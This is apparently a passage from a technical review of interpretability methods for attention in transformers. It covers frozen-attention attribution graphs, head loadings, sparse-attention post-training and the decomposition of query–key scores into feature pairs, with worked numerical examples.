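Frozen graphs also seem to work well for arithmetic and the recall of simple facts. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features for naming a sport, and another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball. The two paths meet at the output and together favour "basketball". The graph therefore shows how the model arrived at basketball and not football, which is the more obvious question, although it does not show why the heads attended to "Jordan".

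The criterion is hard to apply because it requires some idea of where the crux lies, which is often what the researcher wants to find out. One rough warning sign is a graph that traces an output mainly to an earlier copy of the same word, as with "Sally" and "B", but the acronym prompt wouldn't show this sign.

Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on case studies where frozen attention was not much of a problem, and that in many other cases it made their graphs essentially useless. The published graphs are therefore a favourable sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often the method works on an arbitrary prompt.

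### Tests that keep attention fixed

Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph, but they kept the attention patterns at their values from the undisturbed run. These experiments therefore could not detect missing causes that act by changing the attention patterns.

Their main procedure, constrained patching, works as follows:

1. Choose some features and a new value for each, such as zero or the negative of its original activation.
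2. Choose a range of layers, and work out what the MLP outputs in that range would be if the features had the new values and nothing else changed.
3. Fix those outputs and run the rest of the model from the end of the range. Later MLP layers respond to the change as they normally would, while every head keeps its original attention weights.

The graph gives the search feature no edge to the target, which implies that removing the feature will have no effect. If we remove it in this way, with the attention weights frozen at 0.88 and 0.12, the target still receives 2.64, so the prediction appears correct. In the model's normal operation, the target's input would drop to 1.5 and the target would switch off. The frozen test agrees with the graph because both leave out the search feature's effect on the attention weights.

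The edges that are in the graph pass a frozen test almost automatically, so passing is not evidence that the graph is right. If we switch off a source while attention stays fixed, the target loses exactly the value of the edge, because the model multiplies the same vectors by the same matrices that were used to compute that value. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this result is nearly forced for direct edges, and guaranteed if the intervention ends at the layer where the target reads the residual stream.

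The tests can check indirect effects. Suppose that, according to the graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes some output. Suppressing A reduces B more or less by construction, but the test can show whether C and the output then change. The model's own MLP layers determine what follows from the change in B, and they might not behave as the transcoders predict.

On the acronym prompt, suppressing the "Digital" features weakened the features for saying a D in the right place, which is close to automatic. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features also weakened features further along the graph for saying "DA", which is better evidence. On the addition prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku normally answers 95. When the researchers suppressed features for a number ending in 6, the whole pathway for the last digit weakened, the pathway for the rough size of the sum stayed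 mostly intact, and the model answered 98. This is good support for the claim that Haiku computes the last digit and the rough size in parallel, and it doesn't depend on why any head attended where it did.

Even for knock-on effects, the tests are fairly lenient. Fixing the MLP outputs within the chosen range of layers overwrites some or all of the effects there. The researchers usually changed groups of features together, mainly checked the direction of the effects, and chose the range that gave the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero to change the model's answer.

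Their most systematic test covered 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in each graph, applying the change from the layer where the feature reads to two layers later, and recorded how much each downstream feature changed relative to its original activation. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned between the two features over all paths. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of numbers are ordered and equals 1 when the orders are identical, was 0.72.

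This correlation is strong, but it is hard to know how much of it to credit to the graphs, because the comparison includes pairs with direct edges, for which some agreement is built in. The researchers also observe that few pairs combined a low influence in the graph with a large measured effect, which is how a missing cause would normally appear. With attention fixed, however, a feature that acts only by directing attention has a low influence in the graph and a small measured effect, so it counts as agreement. The 0.72 describes how well the graphs predict effects that pass through MLP layers and fixed attention, and it would be the same however much the model relied on the effects that the graphs omit.

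Ameisen and colleagues also fixed attention in a broader comparison. They disturbed both the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the changes in internal activity. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences then grew considerably over further layers. Changes in attention patterns can't have caused this divergence, because attention was fixed in both models. The researchers suspect that the differences in the size of the changes come partly from normalisation, whose denominators are constant only in the replacement model. If the original model had been free to redirect its attention, the two could have diverged in that way too.

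### Interventions that let attention respond

One remedy is to remove a feature in two separate runs, one with attention fixed and one with the model recomputing it. The difference between the results is the part of the effect that depends on changes in attention. For the search feature, the target would stay at 2.64 in the frozen run and fall to 1.5 in the other, so the whole drop of 1.14 would come from changes in attention. This would show that the graph had missed something, but not which heads were responsible or what they were responding to.

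With open-weight models, researchers can change a feature and let the attention heads recompute their patterns. The *circuit-tracer* library allows this because it builds its replacement models on TransformerLens, a widely used package for inspecting and altering a model's internal activity, and supports the same arbitrary interventions. The library's default procedure, iterative patching, instead recalculates the transcoder features within the chosen range of layers, so that they can respond to the change and to each other. Letting features respond is a separate choice from letting attention patterns respond, and anyone who reports an intervention should specify both.

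The paper that introduced the library acknowledges that transcoder circuits often miss features relevant to attention, and lists attribution from attention patterns as future work. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension on open models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model features, has since launched circuit graphs that include attention and trace QK circuits, using work by the OpenMOSS group.

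The same gap exists in models that generate images. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1, which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in several steps. They replaced MLP layers with transcoders and froze the attention patterns, and they acknowledge that their graphs show where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there.

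Their interventions, however, altered features in selected MLP layers and let the rest of the model, including attention, run normally. They then judged the finished image. One experiment concerned objects that the model tends to draw in red even when the prompt asks for another colour, such as a white stop sign. The graph linked a "red" image feature to text features that associate the object with red. Without any intervention, 36.2% of images had the requested colour. Suppressing the red feature alone raised this to 56.2%, and suppressing it together with three text features from the graph raised it to 82.1%.

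This is a harder test than a frozen one, because a change in attention could have spoiled the result. It suggests that a frozen graph can still identify features worth changing when the whole model can change in response. However, the advantage over simpler methods was modest. Choosing the three extra features by how often they were active together with the red feature gave the requested colour in 76.7% of images, which was not significantly different from the result with the graph's choices, although the graph's choices ruined the object less often (13.8% against 21.7%). The interventions were also extreme, multiplying each feature's activation by −80. Because attention could change, some of the improvement may have come from heads attending to different places, which the graph could neither predict nor explain.

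## Finding which heads carried an edge

Removing a feature with and without frozen attention can show that attention patterns mattered on a prompt, but not which heads were responsible. Even GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Since each edge between two tokens is a sum over heads, splitting it into each head's contribution would show which heads supplied most of it.

Finding which heads carried an edge is easy when only one attention layer separates the two features, because we can store the heads' contributions before adding them up. When several layers separate the features, there are far too many contributions to store.

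### Why a transcoder edge is hard to divide

Suppose six attention layers with 12 heads each lie between a source feature and a target feature. In each layer, information can go through one of the heads or skip them by staying in the residual stream. That makes 13 options per layer and 13⁶, or about 4.8 million, possible paths.

Intermediate tokens increase this number. If the source is at token 3 and the target at token 9, the first of two heads can move the information to any of the seven tokens from 3 to 9, and the second head moves it from there to the target. If we count a separate route for each choice of intermediate tokens, the same six layers have about 1.7 billion routes. Kamath and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders don't solve the problem.

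Backpropagation avoids listing the routes, but it leaves only their total.

Searching for the largest routes can recover some of the detail. The greedy search of Dunefsky and colleagues does this and treats each head as a separate step, so its paths show which heads they pass through. But it keeps only a fixed number of paths at each step, so it could miss most of an edge that consists of thousands of small contributions. Kamath and colleagues think a search algorithm might work but leave it for future research.

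We can also test one head at a time by blocking it, recomputing the edge, and measuring the change. This captures everything that passes through the head but requires another backward pass, and the results for different heads don't add up to the edge. For example, if a route that contributes 1.2 to the edge goes through two heads in turn, blocking either head removes the whole 1.2. Each head therefore scores 1.2, for a total of 2.4.

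### A feature checkpoint at every layer

Kamath and colleagues instead put features at every layer of the graph, so that no edge crosses more than one attention layer. They call this checkpointing. A long route becomes a chain of short edges, linked by features that a person can try to interpret. Several heads may still contribute to one edge, but they must all be in the same layer. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each edge therefore has at most 12 head contributions to separate.

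They tried three ways of doing this:

- multi-token transcoders, which replace attention layers with features that combinations of heads carry between tokens;
- SAEs trained on the output of each attention layer, whose features join those of the cross-layer transcoder in the graph;
- SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer, with edges between features in adjacent layers.

Kamath and colleagues chose residual-stream SAEs mainly because of how errors build up. Multi-token transcoders and attention-output SAEs describe what each layer adds to the residual stream. By layer 20, the stream is the sum of everything added so far, so a description in these terms includes the errors from all the earlier layers. They found that these error nodes dominated the attributions. A residual-stream SAE describes the whole vector afresh at each layer, so errors don't accumulate in the same way.

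With residual-stream SAEs, attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear, because the SAEs leave each MLP layer in place between one set of features and the next, whereas a transcoder replaces it. The researchers therefore have to compute edges using the gradient, which is the rate at which the target responds to a very small change in the source.

Multiplying a feature's contribution by the gradient can give a poor estimate of what happens when the feature changes. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. One feature adds 3 to the input and everything else adds −2, so the output is 1. The estimated effect of the feature is 3, but removing it would lower the output by only 1. If everything else added −4, the neuron would be off and the gradient would be zero. The estimated effect would then be zero, although doubling the feature would switch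 the neuron on.

Gradients through attention can mislead too. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), they tend to underestimate the effect of removing an earlier component when a head's softmax is saturated, meaning that nearly all its weight is already on one token. The paper also criticizes attribution graphs more generally for recording how strongly one node influenced another without giving the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone.

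Transcoders come with a runnable replacement model. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that residual-stream SAEs have no equivalent. They use the SAE encoders only to identify active features, and do not use the encoder weights to compute the edges. They also warn that the attributions may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt being studied.

Joining only adjacent layers also makes paths longer, because a path needs one edge for every layer it crosses. A concept that the model simply carries upwards will appear repeatedly. For comparison, in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" prompt, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

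These drawbacks seem acceptable when the question is about attention. The nonlinearity affects the part of an edge that goes through the MLP layer. The part we divide among the heads goes directly through them, and it is still linear once the attention patterns are frozen.

### Head loadings

An edge between two SAE features in adjacent layers has three parts: one through the attention heads, one through the MLP layer and one straight along the residual stream. (The last is zero if the features are at different tokens.) The attention part is a sum with one term per head, and Kamath and colleagues call these terms head loadings:

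$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\, \left(v_t^T O_h V_h v_s\right) A_h$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their decoder vectors. The product $O_h V_h$ is the head's OV matrix, and $A_h$ is its attention weight from the target's token to the source's token. The expression in brackets measures how far the head pushes the residual stream in the target's direction when it copies the source feature.

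This formula differs from the one for transcoder edges in three ways. It replaces the Jacobian, which sums over every route, with a single head's OV matrix and attention weight. It uses the target's decoder vector instead of its encoder vector. And it multiplies by the target's activation as well as the source's.

The extra activation scales the loadings of all heads on an edge equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. It just makes edges into strongly active features larger. The change of vector matters more. Transcoder edges add up to the target's pre-activation, so they account for the feature being active, but loadings only measure how much the heads pushed towards the target's direction. Related features may have similar directions, so a head that mostly supplies a feature for aunts could also get a sizeable loading on an edge into an active feature for uncles.

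For example, take a source with activation 2 and a target with activation 1, and suppose that three heads connect them:

| Head | $v_t^T O_h V_h v_s$ | Attention weight | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.2 |

Head A contributes more than the whole edge because head C's contribution is negative, so the loadings can't be read as ordinary percentages. Attention weights alone would rank C second and wouldn't show that its contribution to the target is negative. The OV matrices alone would make B look nearly as important as A, although B hardly attends to the source's token.

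A researcher who starts with the largest loadings will look only at head A, because head B's loading is small. But B would contribute 1.6 if it attended to the source as strongly as A does, so the reason B attended elsewhere could matter as much to the result as the reason A attended to the source.

Loadings can also miss some of what the heads carry. In many models, the MLP's input includes the output of the heads in the same layer. Information that a head brings from another token can then reach the target through the MLP, and the formula leaves that part out of the head's loading.

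### From a loading to an attention score

Each loading belongs to one head in one layer and to two token positions, which together identify a single attention score. The target's token is the query position, because the head was computing its output there, and the source's token is the key position. If the edge in the example runs from token 3 to token 9, the next step is to examine the score that head A computed at token 9 for token 3.

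This greatly narrows the search. On a ten-token prompt, GPT-2 computes 7,920 attention scores, because each of its 144 heads compares 55 pairs of positions. Once researchers have used the loading to select one of these scores, they can break it down into contributions from pairs of query and key features, which Kamath and colleagues call QK attributions.

A few heads can also account for many edges. On the Aunt Sally prompt, many edges run from "Aunt" features on the first "Aunt" to features on "Sally" that indicate the previous token was "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues found that the same small group of heads carried nearly all the strong ones. Explaining why this information moved therefore requires explaining only a few attention scores.

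A head can have a high loading without the model depending on it. When Kamath and colleagues tested their explanation of this prompt, they had to alter the inputs to the QK circuits of roughly 3–10% of all heads, chosen for their high loadings. They suspect they needed so many because when one head stops attending to a token, another in a later layer may start. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Loadings measure how much each head contributed to the edge in the original run, so a backup head that wasn't needed then may have a loading near zero.

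The search can also start from a pair of tokens instead of an edge. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for studying attention heads that can rank all of a model's heads by how strongly they attend from one chosen token to another. In a text about a trip to Zambia, they found a Zambia feature active on the word "a". The only earlier token related to Zambia was the name of a nonprofit. They looked for a head that attended from "a" to that name, then checked its OV circuit and found that it wrote the Zambia features. The check was necessary because, as with head C, a high attention weight doesn't show what a head contributes.

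### Models trained to attend to less

Kamath and colleagues changed the features without changing the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model and kept cross-layer transcoders. They reasoned that an edge would be easier to divide among heads if fewer heads moved information.

An ordinary head can't ignore a token completely, because the softmax gives every position a weight above zero. Penalising the weights would make many of them tiny, but information could still leak through. Draye and colleagues therefore put a gate on each query–key pair in each head. An open gate leaves the attention weight unchanged, and a closed gate sets it to exactly zero. The probability that a gate is open rises with the attention score:

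$$p_{qk} = \sigma(s_{qk})$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the formula leaves out a scaling constant. The gates use the queries and keys the model already computes, so they add no new parameters and training can start from an existing model's weights.

The training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss at or below a target close to the original loss. The pressure to close gates adjusts automatically, increasing when the model predicts better than the target requires and easing when it predicts worse.

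Very few connections were enough to keep the loss almost unchanged. With 0.22% of its query–key connections, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. Its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and it largely retained its performance on a range of benchmarks. With so few connections left, most heads copy nothing at most tokens.

The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders on both the ordinary and the sparse GPT-2, but not on OLMo-7B, which would have required too much compute. To divide an edge among components, they blocked one component at a time, either a whole head or a single query–key pair within a head. They recomputed the edge without any route through that component and recorded the difference. This took several hours per graph for the ordinary model and several minutes for the sparse one, because a pair with a closed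 gate has a score of exactly zero and doesn't need to be tested.

The comparison used ten pruned graphs, from tasks such as choosing a year later than a given one. To account for 90% of an edge's attribution, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. The reduction in heads is more informative, because the training closed connections directly. A large drop in pairs was therefore expected, but the remaining connections could still have been scattered over just as many heads.

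The main example is the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', where the graph links features for "large" directly to the output "small". In the sparse model, five heads accounted for 80% of this link. All five were in late layers and attended from the last token to "large", so they worked in parallel. The ordinary model needed more than 40 heads to account for the same share. This is a favourable case, since the ratio between the two head counts is more than twice the average.

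The most direct evidence about ordinary models is that figure of more than 40 heads, over a quarter of those in GPT-2. Even a simple link between two words can involve so many heads that naming them all explains little. Checkpoints at every layer would give shorter lists of heads, since each edge could involve at most the 12 heads of one layer. But some of the complexity would probably remain, as a larger number of edges.

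The ordinary model already seems to concentrate most of each edge in a small minority of its pairs, though. The sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer connections, but explaining an edge took only 16 times fewer pairs.

Draye and colleagues conclude that sparse training partly reorganises the model's computation, so the sparse model's circuits can't be treated as simplified copies of the original's. They compared the most important heads in the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 on two tasks and found an overlap of about 40–50%. Each sparse head's connections overlapped with the strongest connections in the corresponding original head by only 5–10%, against 2–5% for heads matched at random. They say that preserving the original circuit was never their aim.

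The experiment therefore shows that a model with very selective attention can predict text about as well as GPT-2, but not that GPT-2 itself works that way. This makes the approach less useful for explaining a model that people already rely on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, names the need to fine-tune a trained model as the approach's main limitation. The sparse version could still suggest a short list of heads to test in the original, although the overlap figures imply that the list would miss about half of the original's important heads.

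## Splitting an attention score into pairs of query and key features

A head loading links an edge to one attention score. We can explain that score by splitting it into terms, one for each pair of a component at the query position and a component at the key position. This works because the residual stream at each position is a sum of components, and multiplying two sums gives one term for every pair.

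Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote GPT-2's attention scores in this form in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Kamath and colleagues later built this decomposition into attribution graphs and called it QK attribution.

### Multiplying out the score

Take an SAE trained on the residual stream at the layer where the head reads it. At the query position, it gives

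$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon_q$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its decoder vector, $b$ is the SAE's constant bias and $\varepsilon_q$ is the error. At the key position, the same SAE gives

$$x_k = \sum_j c_j v_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

where $c_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at that position. Both equations are exact, because the error is whatever the features and the bias leave over.

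Now write $W$ for the head's QK circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$, and insert both sums into the score:

$$s_{qk} = x_q^T W x_k = \Big(\sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon_q\Big)^T W \,\Big(\sum_j c_j v_j + b + \varepsilon_k\Big)$$

Each bracket has three parts, so multiplying out gives nine kinds of term:

| Query side | Key side | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature $i$ | Feature $j$ | $a_i c_j\, v_i^T W v_j$ | When $i$ is active at the query, the head attends more (or less) to positions with $j$ |
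| Feature $i$ | Bias | $a_i\, v_i^T W b$ | Feature $i$ raises or lowers the scores of all key positions alike |
| Feature $i$ | Error | $a_i\, v_i^T W \varepsilon_k$ | Feature $i$ responds to something unidentified at the key |
| Bias | Feature $j$ | $c_j\, b^T W v_j$ | A standing preference for (or against) positions with $j$, whatever the query |
| Bias | Bias | $b^T W b$ | A constant |
| Bias | Error | $b^T W \varepsilon_k$ | A standing preference for something unidentified |
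| Error | Feature $j$ | $c_j\, \varepsilon_q^T W v_j$ | Something unidentified at the query responds to $j$ |
| Error | Bias | $\varepsilon_q^T W b$ | Something unidentified at the query shifts all scores alike |
| Error | Error | $\varepsilon_q^T W \varepsilon_k$ | Unidentified on both sides |

The first kind has one term for every pair of active features. The four kinds with a feature on only one side have one term per feature, and the other four are single numbers. The terms add up to exactly $s_{qk}$, because multiplying out a product doesn't change its value. Some models also add a constant to each query and key vector, and these constants become part of the bias on their own side.

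In a feature–feature term, only the two activations depend on the prompt. The model and the SAE determine the coefficient $v_i^T W v_j$, which measures how strongly the two features affect the head's score when they are active together.

This also removes one reason for freezing attention, which was that two features may produce a score only together. Such a score does not have to be divided between them, because all of it is attributed to the pair.

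Suppose head A from the previous section attends from the second "Aunt" in the Aunt Sally prompt, and its score for "Sally" is 2.0. The numbers in this example are invented, but the features resemble ones that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

- A "name of an aunt or uncle" feature is active at both positions, with activation 2 at "Aunt" and 3 at "Sally". Its coefficient with itself is 0.25, so this pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 1.5.
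- A "first name" feature is active at "Sally". Paired with the query bias, it contributes 0.6.
- All the other terms together contribute −0.1.

### Standing preferences and error terms

The 1.5 would disappear if the aunt-or-uncle feature were not active at the current token, but the 0.6 would remain. This head gives first names a higher score whatever the current token is, and the aunt-or-uncle match adds to that score.

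Ge and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 whose attention comes mainly from a bias term of this kind. It attends to both opening and closing square brackets, regardless of the current token. The head helps compute a feature that is active inside brackets. Copying from an opening bracket activates the feature, and copying from a closing bracket suppresses it. The QK circuit only has to find brackets, because the OV circuit distinguishes opening brackets from closing ones.

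In this simple setting, only six of the nine kinds of term can affect where the head attends. The three with the bias on the key side cannot, because for a given query each has the same value at every key position, and adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. A large term such as "feature $i$ with key bias" could therefore appear near the top of a ranked list and have no effect on where the head attends.

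Five of the nine kinds of term involve an error. We can calculate these terms as precisely as the others, but an error vector has no label and differs from one prompt to the next. Knowing that such a term contributed 0.4 to the score therefore doesn't tell us what the head responded to. Ge and colleagues' SAEs accounted for 99% of the variance of GPT-2's residual stream before the first layer, but only 86% before the last layer.

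Errors on the two sides also compound. If the features and bias supplied 80% of the query and 80% of the key, the terms without errors would make up only 64% of the score. This share varies between heads because each head reads a small subspace, where the SAE's error may be larger or smaller than usual.

A small remainder can also contain large errors that other terms cancel out. The −0.1 in the example might consist of many tiny terms, or of error terms worth +0.8 and feature pairs worth −0.9. It seems sensible to report the total of the error terms separately, even when the leading pairs appear to explain nearly all of the score. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) also have a remainder in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, where they split scores among components they define in advance rather than SAE features.

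### Ranking pairs and ranking features

Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and show the query-side and key-side components next to each other. They can also rank single features by their marginals. A feature's marginal is the sum of its terms with every partner on the other side, including the bias and the error. For query feature $i$, this is

$$m_i = \sum_j a_i c_j\, v_i^T W v_j + a_i\, v_i^T W (b + \varepsilon_k) = a_i\, v_i^T W x_k$$

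If we removed feature $i$ from the query's input and left everything else unchanged, the score would fall by exactly its marginal, $m_i$. Key features have marginals defined the same way, with query and key swapped. The marginals on either side, plus the totals for that side's bias and error, add up to the score. Adding the marginals from both sides would count every feature pair twice.

Here is the example score again, with the remaining −0.1 spread over the other seven cells:

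| Query side | Key: aunt or uncle's name | Key: first name | Key: everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt or uncle's name | 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Bias | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Everything else | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The "first name" feature at "Sally" and the query bias form one of the largest pairs, which contributes 0.6. But the feature's pairs with the rest of the query contribute −0.4 and −0.2, so its marginal is zero and it would come last in a ranking of key features.

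Removing the feature would not change this score, but the head has a standing bias toward first names, which could determine where it attends at tokens where the aunt-or-uncle feature is inactive.

Marginals also don't show which features match which. When "Aunt Mary Sue" appears before "Aunt Mary", Kamath and colleagues found that query-side "Mary" features pair with key-side "token after 'Mary'" features, and that aunt-or-uncle features pair with each other, with little interaction between the two groups. Two lists of marginals would include all four kinds of feature but not show that the head was making two separate matches.

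Ranking by pair also has a weakness, because an SAE often splits one concept into several similar features. If ten features on each side shared the aunt-or-uncle match equally, the 1.5 would become a hundred terms of 0.015 each, and none would stand out. This match would still contribute 0.15 to each feature's marginal. It is reasonable to find the important features by their marginals first, then look at their pairs. Luger and colleagues choose features by their marginals when they draw a head's circuit.

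### Ten thousand pairs for one score

In the later layers of GPT-2, Ge and colleagues' SAEs had about 100 active features per token. With 100 query features and 100 key features, one attention score has 10,000 feature pairs. GPT-2 computes 7,920 scores on a ten-token prompt, which would have 79 million pairs in total if every layer had that many active features. Doubling the number of active features doubles the number of marginals but quadruples the number of pairs.

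Calculating the pairs for one score is not hard. We multiply the query-side feature vectors by $W_Q$ and the key-side ones by $W_K$, which gives vectors with far fewer dimensions. We then take 10,000 dot products between the two sets. Luger and colleagues' tool does this in real time for any pair of positions, with a dictionary of 10 million features.

Deciding which scores and pairs to examine is difficult. Head loadings reduce the number of scores, and ranking reduces the number of pairs, but the highest-ranked pairs can make the computation look simpler than it is. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that even their description of two parallel matches is a great oversimplification, since several other kinds of pair also contributed.

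Looking only at active features also makes the method computationally feasible. A full table of coefficients for 10 million features would have 10¹⁴ entries for a single head, and it would have the same interference problem as Ameisen and colleagues' wiring diagram.

### Normalisation and position

Kamath and colleagues first apply a linear version of normalisation to the feature vectors, and any constant it adds becomes part of the bias. If the denominators at the two positions are $n_q$ and $n_k$, this divides every term from the SAE by $n_q n_k$.

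The terms still add up to the score, but a feature's marginal no longer predicts exactly how the score would change if we removed the feature. In the example, removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the query should lower the score from 2.0 to 0.8. If the removal also made the query's denominator 10% smaller, the remaining terms would all grow by a ninth, and the score would be about 0.89. The denominators also differ between key positions, so the terms with the key bias are no longer exactly the same at every position.

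Rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, cause a bigger complication. They group the dimensions of each query and key vector into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with different speeds for different pairs. The dot product depends only on the difference between the two rotations, so the score becomes

$$s_{qk} = x_q^T\, W_Q^T R_{k-q} W_K\, x_k$$

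where $R_{k-q}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The expansion works as before for any one pair of positions, because the rotation is then a known matrix. But a pair of features no longer has one coefficient. It has a different coefficient for each distance.

Suppose the aunt-or-uncle features use only one pair of dimensions, which rotates by 0.1 radians per token, and contribute 1.5 to the score at distance zero. At 8 tokens they contribute 1.5 × cos(0.8), or about 1.05. At 20 tokens they contribute about −0.62, so the same match reduces the score. A real head combines many rotation speeds, so a match's contribution can favor nearby tokens or hardly change with distance. The bias–bias term also depends on distance in such a model, so it can influence where the head attends.

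A feature pair that is strong at one distance therefore may not be strong at another. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes a way to keep one fixed matrix per head even with bias and rotary terms, which would make heads easier to compare across positions. Kamath and colleagues describe their formula for heads without rotary embeddings and say that the approach extends to the common variants.

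GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the residual stream contains information about position. The SAE sometimes represents this information in features. Ge and colleagues, for example, traced the high score that one head gives to the preceding token to a group of features that gather information from the position vectors. But an SAE may also leave part of this information in its error, or mix it with meaning in a single feature, such as one for names near the start of a text.

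Leaving out position can make an explanation incomplete even if every feature has a clear label. In the Aunt Sally prompt, a "first name" feature at the first "Sally" pairs with a "title preceding a name" feature at "Aunt". If "Mr." and "Dr." had also appeared earlier in the text, the "first name" feature would match all three titles, although only the nearest one belongs to Sally. Information about position would presumably be needed to single out that title. Kamath and colleagues leave this question to future work.

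### Separating what is usual from what is specific

The SAE's bias is the same at every position, so it can't represent what is typical of a particular position, such as the second token in a text. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) instead uses an average that changes with position. A crosscoder is a dictionary like an SAE, but a single set of features reconstructs the activations of several layers. The paper is mainly about how features interact in MLP layers, but an appendix extends the analysis to attention.

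The researchers first compute the model's mean activation at each position over a dataset. They then train the crosscoder on the difference between the actual activation and this mean, so that its features describe only what is specific to the text. If $\mu$ is the mean and $\delta$ is the sum of the active features, each weighted by its activation, the score is

$$s_{qk} = \mu_q^T W \mu_k + \mu_q^T W \delta_k + \delta_q^T W \mu_k + \delta_q^T W \delta_k$$

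(The head's own constants, if it has any, belong with the means.) The four terms have distinct meanings:

- Mean query with mean key gives the head's usual pattern over positions, such as attending to the whole text evenly or only to the last few tokens.
- Mean query with specific key shows which tokens attract the head whatever the query is.
- Specific query with mean key shows which query tokens raise the scores in general. This effect is usually much the same at all key positions, so the softmax removes most of it.
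- Specific query with specific key contains the matches between particular content at the two positions.

In the Aunt Sally example, most of the standing preference for first names would fall under mean query with specific key, and most of the aunt-or-uncle match under the last term. The split's main advantage over a constant bias is that its first term separates position-based preferences from everything else. The split has four terms instead of nine because it treats the crosscoder's reconstruction as the activation, leaving out the reconstruction errors.

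The researchers then expand the last term into feature pairs, as in QK attribution, and find that few pairs have large coefficients. In their example, one pair is far stronger than any other between the two positions. If this were typical, a short list of pairs might approximate an attention layer well.

The evidence for that is still limited. The paper's main model has only 33 million parameters, and its main crosscoder keeps about 20 features active per token, which already reduces the 10,000 pairs to about 400. The researchers have also not yet worked out how to handle normalisation.

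### The precursors of 2024

Three projects from mid-2024 contain most of the components of QK attribution. All three worked mainly on GPT-2 and used a task called indirect object identification, in which the model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found the attention heads responsible, including those at the end of the circuit, called name movers, which attend to the right name and copy it.

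Ge and colleagues held attention fixed and traced the output back through transcoders and OV circuits. They then picked out the attention scores that mattered and split them into pairs of query and key features, which they could trace further back in the same way. Their expansion treats the residual stream as the sum of the outputs of earlier layers, each with its own dictionary. This identifies the layer that produced each feature, but the errors of all those dictionaries enter the score.

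Ge and colleagues' comparison of two prompts is a good argument for looking at features as well as heads, because a list of heads would not distinguish the two cases. The answer is "Mary" whether the sentence begins "When John and Mary" or "When Mary and John", and the same heads are involved, but the name movers attend to "Mary" through different features. The key feature marks a name that follows "and" when "Mary" comes second, and a person or thing likely to be the main topic of the text when "Mary" comes first. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous and note that an analysis of particular inputs might not generalise.

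Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached a related conclusion by a different method in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They split the outputs of attention layers into features, a bias and an error, and studied how the model represents which name is repeated. The features suggested that it represents whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

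To check this without relying on the SAEs, they replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. Changing all the names and adding filler text, while keeping the name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right answer. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

This helps explain what later heads have in their queries, but not how they use it. The paper lists QK circuits among the things it leaves unexplained. But Kamath and colleagues credit the project with some analysis of how key features in a later head pair with features that an earlier head passes on.

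Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, wanted a list of feature pairs that would hold for all prompts. They argued that ordinary SAEs waste capacity because much of the variation in queries and keys never affects the attention pattern. For example, changing a score from −8 to −6 barely changes the pattern if both scores are nearly zero after the softmax.

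They therefore trained two dictionaries for each of three layers of GPT-2, one to produce the queries and one to produce the keys. They trained the dictionaries mainly to reproduce the original attention patterns. Each dictionary had 2,400 features, of which about 14 to 20 were active at a time.

With 12 heads per layer, this gives about 69 million possible combinations of a query feature, a key feature and a head. Wynroe and Sharkey then trained a mask that sets a combination's contribution to zero unless it helps reproduce the attention patterns. The mask removed over 99.9% of the combinations, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. The reconstructed patterns still looked highly accurate.

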